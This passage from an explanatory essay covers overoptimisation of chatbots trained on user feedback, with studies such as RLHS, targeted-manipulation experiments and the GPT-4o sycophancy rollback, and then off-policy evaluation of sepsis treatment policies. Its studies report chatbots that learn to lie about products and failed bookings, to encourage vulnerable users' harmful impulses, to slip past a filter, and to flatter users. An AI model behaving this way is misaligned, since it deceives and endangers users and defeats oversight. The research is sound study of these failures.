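In one of the study's test conversations, a simulated customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. Option A was 8K and cost \$1,860, option B had no stated resolution and cost \$1,010, and option C was 8K and cost \$1,438. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B was 8K, and the customer bought it, whereas a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

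Suppose an 8K television is worth \$2,000 to the customer and any other television \$600. Suppose also that one in five televisions with no stated resolution is 8K, but after the false claim the customer is 95 per cent sure that B is 8K.

| Chatbot's advice | Purchase | Net value the customer expects | True average net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is the cheapest television listed as 8K | C | \$562 | \$562 |
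| B is 8K and the cheapest | B | \$920 | −\$130 |

The customer's confidence in B is 75 percentage points too high, and the feature is worth \$1,400, so the false claim inflates the expected value by \$1,050. An immediate rating therefore favours the false claim, even though it leaves the customer \$692 worse off on average.

### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences of bad advice, because waiting for real customers to experience them would be slow and sometimes unethical. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). A language model plays a customer who consults chatbots at two shops and decides what to buy. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then supplies the outcome, such as whether the purchased television is 8K. The simulated customer chooses which shop gave better service only after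 learning the outcome.

Each choice gives one preference pair, and the team trained chatbots on these pairs with both DPO and PPO. For comparison, they built immediate-feedback pairs the same way but without revealing the outcome. Each task had 10,000 training pairs. Llama-3.1-70B acted as both customer and world model, and the chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

In "partial hindsight", the customer learns only some of the facts, typically about the item they bought. In "oracle hindsight", they learn everything. Liang and colleagues also prove that seeing further ahead brings a rating closer to one based on the full outcome. If the evaluator sees $N$ steps beyond the first, the later steps can change a comparison by at most

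$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, and $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible at a step. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward range of 1, the limit falls from 9 points at $N=0$ to about 1.1 at $N=20$. This result concerns how far ahead the evaluator sees, and assumes that the outcomes shown are accurate.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

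The study's true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Satisfaction ratings are rescaled to range from −1 to 1, and "Hindsight" means partial hindsight.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
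| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback produced nearly perfect ratings but poor purchases. Since only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something without the feature they needed. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell, which fits Aouad and colleagues' definition of overoptimisation. PPO did more harm than DPO, and Liang and colleagues report that the difference was statistically significant.

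The utility figures avoid the circular evaluation of the tutoring study because they depend on product details and prices, not the judge's opinion. However, the customers making the purchases were still simulated. To check their realism, the team asked 30 people to compare the two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the simulated customer in all ten. That is encouraging, but it would happen about one time in twenty even if the true rate of agreement were 74 per cent.

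In the main human study, 200 people each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios. They chose which questions to ask, read replies generated in advance by one of two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. "Regret" is the share who chose to return the item.

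| Training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a live test that collected only those would not have distinguished an honest adviser from a misleading one. The second ratings differed by more than a point. There were only ten scenarios, and the participants were not spending their own money, but hindsight training did consistently better across the scenarios.

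Simulated tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. Training only on shopping conversations also affected general truthfulness. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a test of how well a model recognises invented facts, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and was 0.58 after hindsight training.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

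Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied what happens when only some users approve of harmful replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad rather than from pairs. After each round of training, the new model held more conversations and received more ratings.

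In one task, the chatbot acted as a therapist to simulated users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some of them gave a thumbs up when it supported the temptation, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage them. In a travel-booking task, the booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. It also became more willing to nudge undecided users towards harmful actions and to agree with extreme political opinions.

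These results are partly built into the experiment, since the researchers designed the users to reward such replies. The researchers learned more when they limited this behaviour to a small share of the therapy users, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users appeared independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful impulses, while giving almost everyone else appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the wording that distinguished the groups.

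Rarity does not protect these users, partly because the exact solution to the standard training objective treats each situation separately. If the model can tell two kinds of user apart, the optimal policy for one kind does not depend on how many of the other there are. Having fewer training examples from a rare group may slow learning, but it does not change the optimal policy for that group.

Targeting also makes the harm easy to miss. If 2 per cent of conversations are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, and for toxic language. Scores often changed little even when every user was exploitable, and did not change when only 2 per cent were.

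The team tried two main safeguards. One mixed standard safety data into training, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total. The added data did improve benchmark scores, which could have made the models look safer than they were. The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations and remove them before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

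Asking the therapy model to reason before replying did not restore its judgement either. It almost always justified encouraging a harmful act by claiming that this would benefit the user.

Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour. But the study used only simulated users, so it can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour.

### What real users reward

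Meta tested a related method with real users in 2025. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team chose hearts partly because users were more likely to be active in their second week if the chatbot's replies to them on the first day had earned more hearts. As at Pinterest, this was a correlation, and it may not hold once a model is trained to earn hearts.

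The team fitted a reward model to a million logged replies. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of hearts. But they had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how the score would behave once a chatbot was trained to maximise it.

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. During training, they repeatedly picked the best of four candidate replies and applied a KL penalty. A live test compared three weights for the hearts reward, with at least a million prompts for each.

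| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

As the reward model predicted, the new replies earned more hearts. The largest gain was about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages, and it came with a 16 per cent lower score from a separate helpfulness model. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Training rewarded goodbyes because people often leave a heart when they finish a chat. In the logs, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

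*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated improvement of a deployed chatbot, reports similar faults in models that predict thumbs-up ratings. Users often left useful clarifying questions unrated and waited for the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play, had a very different share of positive ratings from others, so the model could predict a rating from the topic, regardless of the reply's quality. The team decided not to use these models directly in reinforcement learning and kept their predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, which limits the models' influence but does not remove their biases.

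Evidence from Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggests that users sometimes approve of harmful help outside experiments too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. They found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

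Ratings were well below average, however, when the conversation showed that a user had already acted on the chatbot's advice, such as by sending a message it had drafted. These users often regretted doing so, which fits the argument for hindsight. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. These comparisons are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

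Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite harmful help. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of harmful help. The model therefore lacked the strong bias found in the raw ratings, but it did not correct for that bias.

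### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem on a much larger scale with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trained its updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

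Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics and coding, personality, and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, and a live test with a small number of users also seemed positive. Such tests recorded ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they relied heavily on the kind of approval the update had helped to optimise.

Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. They worried about its tone and style but did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company followed its favourable measurements over the testers' impressions and launched the update.

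The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knew directly what it changed, what its tests showed and why it launched, but its explanation of the cause is less certain. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each apparently beneficial alone, together made the model more sycophantic. It believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. The post-mortem reports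 no experiment that removed one change at a time.

The suspected combination could work as follows. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point lower than a frank one on the main reward, but two points higher on each of two new signals. If one new signal is added with a weight of 0.2 and the main reward has a weight of 0.8, the flattering reply scores 0.4 points lower overall. If both new signals are added at 0.2 each and the main reward's weight falls to 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. A team that tested each new signal separately would therefore never see the flattering reply score higher overall.

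OpenAI was more definite in its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It is unclear whether measuring return visits would have helped. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, one candidate for the April update won live tests because users came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic. If that account is right, even a measure closer to retention favoured the wrong model.

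After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when live tests looked good. It also planned to give expert testing more weight, improve its offline and live tests, and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. These scores are also a proxy, but they target a failure that the thumbs signal had rewarded. The *GPT-5 System Card* claims significant progress in reducing sycophancy.

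### Simulated hindsight is also a proxy

Sceptics can make the same objection to RLHS. A simulated outcome is still a prediction, so training may exploit the world model's mistakes instead of the customer's. Liang and colleagues reply that these mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating just by raising the customer's hopes.

That removes one incentive to mislead, but another remains. In the television example, suppose the world model assigns an 80 per cent probability to a television with no stated resolution being 8K, when the true probability is 20 per cent. Its estimate of the average value of buying B would then be \$710, against \$562 for C. A customer who heard the truth would buy C, so the chatbot would still gain by falsely claiming that B is 8K.

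Small errors would not have this effect, because B's average value overtakes C's only when the world model's estimate of the chance that B is 8K passes about 69 per cent. With preference pairs, a smaller error is enough, because they ignore how much better one option is than the other. B is the better purchase whenever it turns out to be 8K, so it wins most comparisons once the estimate passes 50 per cent.

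In the shopping experiment, a weaker world model did only slightly worse. PPO training reached a true utility of 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model simulated them. However, product features are easy to check, which makes this a favourable case for a weaker world model.

Partial hindsight can also leave out facts that matter. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost \$950 and B cost \$770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only A, and the customer bought it. A customer who later learns only that A has adjustable racks doesn't know they overpaid by \$180, so they have no reason to complain.

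Simulated hindsight should help most when users give their ratings too early but a simulator can access the relevant facts without relying on the chatbot's claims. Such facts include a product's specifications, a failed booking and the result of running code. The operator can check the simulator by asking a sample of real customers for a second rating after delivery, or by comparing its predictions with actual returns.

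Another approach, used in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), is to predict several kinds of user behaviour at different times. The paper argues that separate predictions make it easier to see which behaviour a policy is exploiting and to penalise it. For instance, a cheerful goodbye might raise the predicted chance of a heart while lowering that of another question.

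Hindsight is less useful for emotional or political advice, where there may be no product table to consult and the chatbot may change how the user judges the result. A user who comes to believe a conspiracy theory may still be grateful for it months later, as Bob was in Carroll and colleagues' example. Asking for the rating later would not fix this, and neither would accurately simulating that later rating.

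## Sepsis treatment policies judged from hospital records

Hospital records include the final outcome, which the chatbot ratings lacked. Sepsis is organ damage caused by infection, and intensive-care doctors adjust two main treatments for it every few hours. Intravenous fluids help restore circulation but can overload the lungs, and vasopressors raise blood pressure but also carry risks. Letting an untested policy choose these doses for real patients would be unethical, so researchers use existing records to estimate how patients would have fared under it.

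Studies of sepsis treatment usually divide each hospital stay into four-hour steps and each of two treatments into five dose levels, which makes 25 combinations. The doctors' treatment choices are the behaviour policy, written $\mu$ here, and $\pi$ is the new policy. Survival is much closer to the long-run objective than a click or a rating, so a wrong target is less of a worry. The main difficulty is estimating survival under doses that doctors rarely gave.

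### Reweighting past patients

A patient's outcome is evidence about a new policy to the extent that the policy would have treated her in the same way. Importance sampling turns this into a weight. If $G_i$ is the outcome of patient $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are her recorded state and dose at step $t$, then

$$\rho_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})},\qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,G_i.$$

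For a single decision, it is easy to see why this works. Doctors choose dose $a$ with probability $\mu(a)$, so the average of the weighted outcomes is

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid a]=\sum_a\pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}[G\mid a],$$

which is the average outcome under the new policy. The cancellation requires overlap, because $\mu(a)$ can't be zero for any dose that $\pi$ uses.

Rare doses can produce large importance weights even when $\mu(a)$ is well above zero. Suppose doctors give a certain dose 5 per cent of the time and the new policy gives it 90 per cent of the time. Each time a patient receives that dose, her importance weight grows by a factor of $0.9/0.05=18$, so after three such steps it is $18^3=5{,}832$.

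Only one patient in 8,000 would receive that dose three times in a row, so a sample of 500 has about a 6 per cent chance of including one. If it includes one who survives, and survival is scored as 1, that patient alone adds nearly 12 to an estimate that should never exceed 1. Otherwise the estimate depends mostly on the three or four patients who received the dose twice, each with a weight of about 34.

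Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i\rho_i\,G_i}{\sum_i\rho_i}.$$

This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes, although it introduces some bias in small samples. But in the sample with the unusual patient, her outcome has about 98 per cent of the total weight and almost entirely determines the estimate.

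The effective sample size expresses this as a number of patients:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\rho_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when one patient has all the weight. It is about 1.05 with the unusual patient in the sample and rises to about 4 without her, even though the sample then contains nobody whom doctors treated as the policy would. A low effective sample size is therefore a clear warning, but a higher one doesn't guarantee that the important patients are in the data.

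### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) avoids these weights. It trains a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ to predict the eventual outcome if a patient in state $s$ receives dose $a$ now and the new policy chooses every later dose. Each round of training fits the model to the recorded reward plus the previous round's prediction for the next state:

$$\hat Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_Q\sum_{i,t}\Big(Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})-r_{i,t}-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{i,t+1})\,\hat Q_k(s_{i,t+1},a')\Big)^2.$$

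Here $r$ is the reward at a step and $\gamma$ discounts later ones. At the last step of a stay there is no later state, so the model learns the final outcome directly, and repeated rounds carry that information back to earlier decisions. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction at the start of each stay:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{FQE}}=\frac1n\sum_i\hat V(s_{i,0}),\qquad \hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a).$$

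FQE estimates a value for every dose, but its estimates for doses that doctors almost never chose in similar patients are extrapolations. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) describes how an error about an untried action spreads to the values of earlier decisions when a policy also learns from such estimates. Wanjari's remedy lowers the reward of recorded cases that are far from their nearest neighbours in the data. On a sepsis dataset, it raised agreement with doctors in the last few steps of a stay from 75 to 86 per cent, but higher agreement doesn't show that a policy improves on doctors' decisions.

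The doubly robust estimator combines prediction with reweighting. For a single decision, it starts with the prediction and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\Big[\hat V(s_i)+\rho_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose the new policy always gives dose D, which doctors gave to 100 of 1,000 similar patients. The model predicts that 90 per cent of patients on D will survive, but only 80 per cent do. Each of the 100 patients has a weight of 10, and their average error is −0.10, so the correction is $\tfrac{1}{1000}\times100\times10\times(-0.10)=-0.10$, which lowers the estimate from 0.90 to the correct 0.80.

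The method is called doubly robust because, given enough data, its estimate is accurate if either the prediction model or the weights are correct. If both are wrong, accuracy is not guaranteed. An analyst who believed that doctors gave D to 20 per cent of patients would use a weight of 5 and get an estimate of 0.85.

Over a whole stay, the estimator makes a correction at every step. With $\tilde w_{i,t}$ as patient $i$'s share of the total weight up to step $t$, the self-normalised version is

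$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\hat V(s_{i,0})+\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i\tilde w_{i,t}\Big[r_{i,t}+\gamma\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big].$$

None of these formulas can add patients who are missing from the records. In *APRIL*, Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) tried to fill the gaps by using language models to predict what a patient's blood test would have shown after a different dose of potassium or sodium. The predictions improved the estimates in most cases, especially when the new policy's doses differed greatly from the recorded ones, though the benefit levelled off as more predictions were added. Potassium and sodium are a favourable case because the reward depends on one blood test a few hours later. In sepsis, the language model would have to predict survival after a long series of doses.

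### Letting a critic choose among likely doses

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, designed a language-model policy with these estimators in mind. Their system, R-LLMC, fine-tunes Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to imitate the doctors in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The model reads 20 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, as text and writes a vasopressor level $v$ and a fluid level $f$, each from 0 to 4.

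Off-policy evaluation needs the probability of each dose, which free text doesn't readily provide. R-LLMC reads the model's probabilities for the five valid digits only and rescales them to sum to one. It does this once for the vasopressor and then for the fluid after each possible vasopressor level:

$$p(v,f\mid o)=p(v\mid o)\,p(f\mid o,v),$$

where $o$ is the text describing the patient. This gives exact probabilities for all 25 combinations.

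The proxy reward comes from a separate numerical model, the critic, which learns from recorded survival and death to predict the long-run value of each dose combination. At every step, R-LLMC draws eight candidates from the imitation model and picks the one the critic scores highest. Each critic network has two outputs that predict the same value. R-LLMC favours candidates on which these roughly agree, since a large gap suggests that the data contain little evidence about that dose.

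The choice still has exact probabilities. Rank the doses by the critic's preference, and let $F(a)$ be the total probability that the imitation model gives to dose $a$ and everything ranked below it. Let $F^-(a)$ be the same total without $a$. The best of $N$ draws ranks no higher than $a$ if all $N$ draws rank no higher than $a$, so

$$\pi_N(a)=F(a)^N-F^-(a)^N.$$

For example, suppose the imitation model assigns probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a low, medium and high dose, and the critic scores higher doses more highly. With eight draws, the policy gives the low dose with probability $0.6^8\approx0.02$, the medium dose with probability $0.9^8-0.6^8\approx0.41$ and the high dose with probability $1-0.9^8\approx0.57$.

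Best-of-8 can make a dose at most eight times as likely as the imitation model does, and the best-of-n formula gives an upper limit of about 1.2 on the KL divergence between the two. These limits apply to each decision, but a typical stay in the test set has nearly ten. They also apply to distance from the imitation model rather than from the real doctors' decisions.

### Why the language model never saw outcomes

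Pei and colleagues could have trained the language model on survival directly. The usual reinforcement-learning update would be

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(G-b)\sum_t\sum_\ell\nabla\log\pi(w_{t,\ell}\mid\cdot)\Big],$$

where $w_{t,\ell}$ is token $\ell$ of the dose at step $t$, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average outcome. The single outcome $G$ multiplies every term. If a patient died, training would discourage all the doses she received, including any that helped her.

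This update also requires outcomes under the model's own doses, but the records contain only outcomes under the doctors' doses. Correcting for the difference would require the same products of ratios as importance sampling, so a few patients could dominate training. If one model wrote the dose and explanation together, training it on survival would also shape its explanations. In R-LLMC, a separate model writes the explanation after the dose is fixed, so a persuasive explanation can't change the treatment.

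These are good reasons for caution, but the study includes no language model trained on outcomes for comparison. Overoptimisation is also still possible when the language model isn't trained on outcomes, because picking the candidate that the critic scores highest out of eight favours doses that the critic overrates.

### A gain that depends on two patients

The team tested R-LLMC on the records of 500 patients not used for training. The table gives its estimated value and those of several other policies. "Ratios capped" is the share of single-step probability ratios that the team capped because they fell below 1/20 or above 20.

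| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | FQE value | Effective patients | Ratios capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, as modelled | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 | 500 | 0% |
| Numerical model imitating doctors | −0.481 (−0.819 to 0.896) | 0.583 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| R-LLMC | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Numerical imitator with the same critic and filter | 0.880 (0.788 to 0.999) | 0.711 | 1.5 | 48% |
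| Critic's top dose out of all 25 | 0.931 (0.847 to 1.057) | 0.684 | 1.1 | 92% |
| Random doses | −1.498 (−1.996 to 0.838) | 0.395 | 1.0 | 0.8% |

R-LLMC's doubly robust value is 0.214 higher than the doctors', with a 95 per cent interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Survival scores +1 and death −1, and each four-hour step after the first reduces the size of the score by 1 per cent.

If every test patient had survived a stay of the same length, the average would have been about 0.92. A value of 0.881 would mean that about 2 per cent of patients died, when in fact 15 per cent did. The gain is implausible if taken literally, because a change in two treatments is very unlikely to prevent more than four-fifths of deaths. Pei and colleagues caution that their values are not estimates of changes in mortality.

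The effective sample size for R-LLMC is 1.9 out of 500. One patient has two-thirds of the total weight by the end of the stay, and only three have weights above ten times the average. The reported interval can't fully reflect this problem because it comes from resampling the 500 patients while keeping the fitted models fixed. It therefore leaves out uncertainty about the models and about kinds of patients who are missing from the sample.

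A model trained to copy doctors should have a value close to theirs, so the imitation policies can be used to check the estimators. FQE passes this check, but the doubly robust estimator gives −0.481 for the numerical imitator and −0.108 for the language model before selection, compared with 0.667 for the doctors. Small differences from the fitted doctors' policy are enough to cause this, because the ratios multiply across steps. If ten steps in a row each have a ratio of 1.5, the patient's weight is 58.

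Capping the ratios limits such weights but introduces bias. For R-LLMC, the cap probably acts mostly on very small ratios, where doctors gave a dose that the policy almost never would. In the three-dose example, the low dose has a ratio of about 0.03 relative to the imitation model, so the cap would raise that ratio to 0.05. Removing the cap lowered R-LLMC's estimate only from 0.881 to 0.877, but this is weak reassurance because so few patients determine the result.

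Choosing the critic's highest-rated dose from all 25 combinations gave almost the same FQE value as R-LLMC (0.684 against 0.685), but far more ratios were capped because doctors seldom gave that dose. Limiting the choice to the imitation model's candidates therefore kept the policy closer to recorded practice but barely changed its estimated value. The language model wasn't essential either, since a numerical imitation model did at least as well with the same critic. Pei and colleagues draw the same conclusion and credit the gain to the selection step.

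The study provides little evidence about where overoptimisation might begin. Going from four candidates to eight lowered the doubly robust value from 0.977 to 0.881 and left the FQE value almost unchanged. The effective sample of patients was so small that the drop could be noise, and the team didn't test more than eight candidates.

### Do the two estimators support each other?

Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the doubly robust and FQE estimates as stronger evidence than either alone, because noisy weights threaten one and extrapolation threatens the other. But the doubly robust estimate is the FQE estimate plus a correction. For R-LLMC, the correction is $0.881-0.685=0.196$, and for the doctors it is $0.667-0.567=0.100$. The reported gain therefore splits into

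$$0.214=\underbrace{0.118}_{\text{FQE gain}}+\underbrace{0.096}_{\text{difference in corrections}}.$$

More than half the doubly robust gain comes directly from FQE, and the rest comes from weights that a few patients dominate. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the two methods also agreed about other policies, but for random doses the doubly robust value is below −1, the worst possible outcome, while FQE gives +0.395.

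The critic and the FQE models may also share errors because the team trained them separately but on the same patients' records. If those records happen to make a rare dose look safe, the critic will favour it and FQE may also rate it highly. Fitting the critic on one half of the patients and FQE on the other would reduce this risk, although both halves would still reflect the same hospital's practices.

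At a second site, Peking University Third Hospital, Pei and colleagues dealt with poor overlap by changing the policies they evaluated. They kept the language model as it was, refitted the critic and evaluation models to local records, and compared only the five vasopressor levels. They then blended each policy $q$ with the fitted doctors' policy:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{site}}=\mu+\lambda\,(q-\mu),$$

with $\lambda$ small enough to keep every ratio between 1/20 and 20. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the estimate more stable but less informative about the original policy.

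Among 571 patients, 34 per cent of whom died, the blended R-LLMC policy had a doubly robust value estimate 0.058 higher than the doctors', with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The blended random policy had the same estimated value as the doctors, 0.330. Because the evaluation didn't distinguish partly random dosing from the doctors' treatment, it does little to confirm a treatment policy.

### Training inside a simulated patient

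Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, trained a language model on simulated outcomes. They first fitted a "world model" to records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database with about 20,000 suitable stays. Given a patient's history and a proposed dose, the world model predicts the patient's measurements four hours later and her risk of dying within 90 days.

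The policy, SepsisAgent, proposes several doses, receives the world model's prediction for each and then chooses a dose. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 and on examples that ended in the doctors' actual doses, then trained it with reinforcement learning on whole simulated stays. The reward was 15 points for survival and −15 for death, with smaller rewards for improving organ function and falling lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. There was a 10-point penalty for breaking treatment guidelines.

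The world model fills in missing outcomes with its own predictions, so the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. It distinguishes fairly well between patients who die and those who survive, with an AUC of 0.80. As with the tutors' student model, that doesn't show whether it can rank different doses for the same patient.

One example in the paper is somewhat concerning. The patient had a platelet count of 151. The world model predicted that after four hours the count would be 59 with a low fluid dose, 220 with a medium one and 181 with a very high one. It predicted urine output of 56, 1,719 and 679 millilitres, respectively. These predictions follow no sensible pattern, yet SepsisAgent chose the very high dose, citing the predicted drop in lactate. The simulated patient's next record contained a negative level of a liver enzyme, which is impossible.

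Wu and colleagues based their main results on recorded stays of 725 patients outside the training set and three off-policy estimators, rather than on the simulator.

| Policy | Doubly robust | Weighted importance sampling | Weighted per-decision | Follows guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 5.06 | 5.27 | 10.82 | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 7.79 | 7.34 | 18.76 | 78.0% |
| WD3QNE, an earlier numerical policy | 8.72 | 12.07 | 23.20 | 87.6% |
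| OpenAI's o3 with the world model and guidelines | 9.46 | 10.27 | 22.95 | 96.9% |
| SepsisAgent | 10.01 | 11.14 | 23.40 | 98.0% |

SepsisAgent ranks first on two of the three estimators. But the paper gives no margins of error or effective sample sizes, and the doctors' row shows that the columns don't measure quite the same thing. About a third of the patients in the full dataset died within 90 days, so survival and death alone would give the doctors an average of about 5, but the third estimator gives them more than twice that.

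The formula for the per-decision method suggests why. It weights each reward by the ratios up to that step only, $\rho_{i,t}$, and divides by the total weight of the patients still under treatment:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WPDIS}}=\sum_t\gamma^t\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,t\le T_i}\rho_{i,t}\,r_{i,t}}{\sum_{i:\,t\le T_i}\rho_{i,t}},$$

where $T_i$ is the last step of patient $i$'s stay. Suppose two patients each have a weight of 1 and earn 15 points for surviving, one at the end of the first step and one at the end of the second. Ignoring discounting, the formula adds $15/2$ for the first step and $15/1$ for the second, for a total of 22.5. The true average is 15. Stays of different lengths can therefore push the estimate above any value that a policy could achieve.

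The doubly robust formula in the paper also looks wrong. At each step it multiplies by the cumulative ratio when it should use only that step's ratio, so the ratios from early steps are counted repeatedly. This may be a misprint that isn't in the code. The paper also doesn't explain how it obtained dose probabilities for a policy that writes free text and consults a simulator before deciding.

The untrained model's result is another reason for doubt. It scored well above the doctors on all three estimators, even though it broke the guidelines in 22 per cent of cases. In Pei and colleagues' evaluation, Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning scored far below the doctors. The two studies used different patients, prompts and rewards, so their results needn't match, but results that differ this much for such similar models are a poor basis for choosing a treatment.

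The safety checks don't depend on importance weights. SepsisAgent's 98 per cent guideline adherence partly measures how well training worked, because training penalised violations. Wu and colleagues also counted two kinds of extreme dosing that they never penalised directly: giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with dangerously low blood pressure, and giving a high vasopressor dose to a patient whose pressure was already high. SepsisAgent did the first in 0.08 per cent of decisions and the second in 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.35 and 0.19 per cent for doctors.

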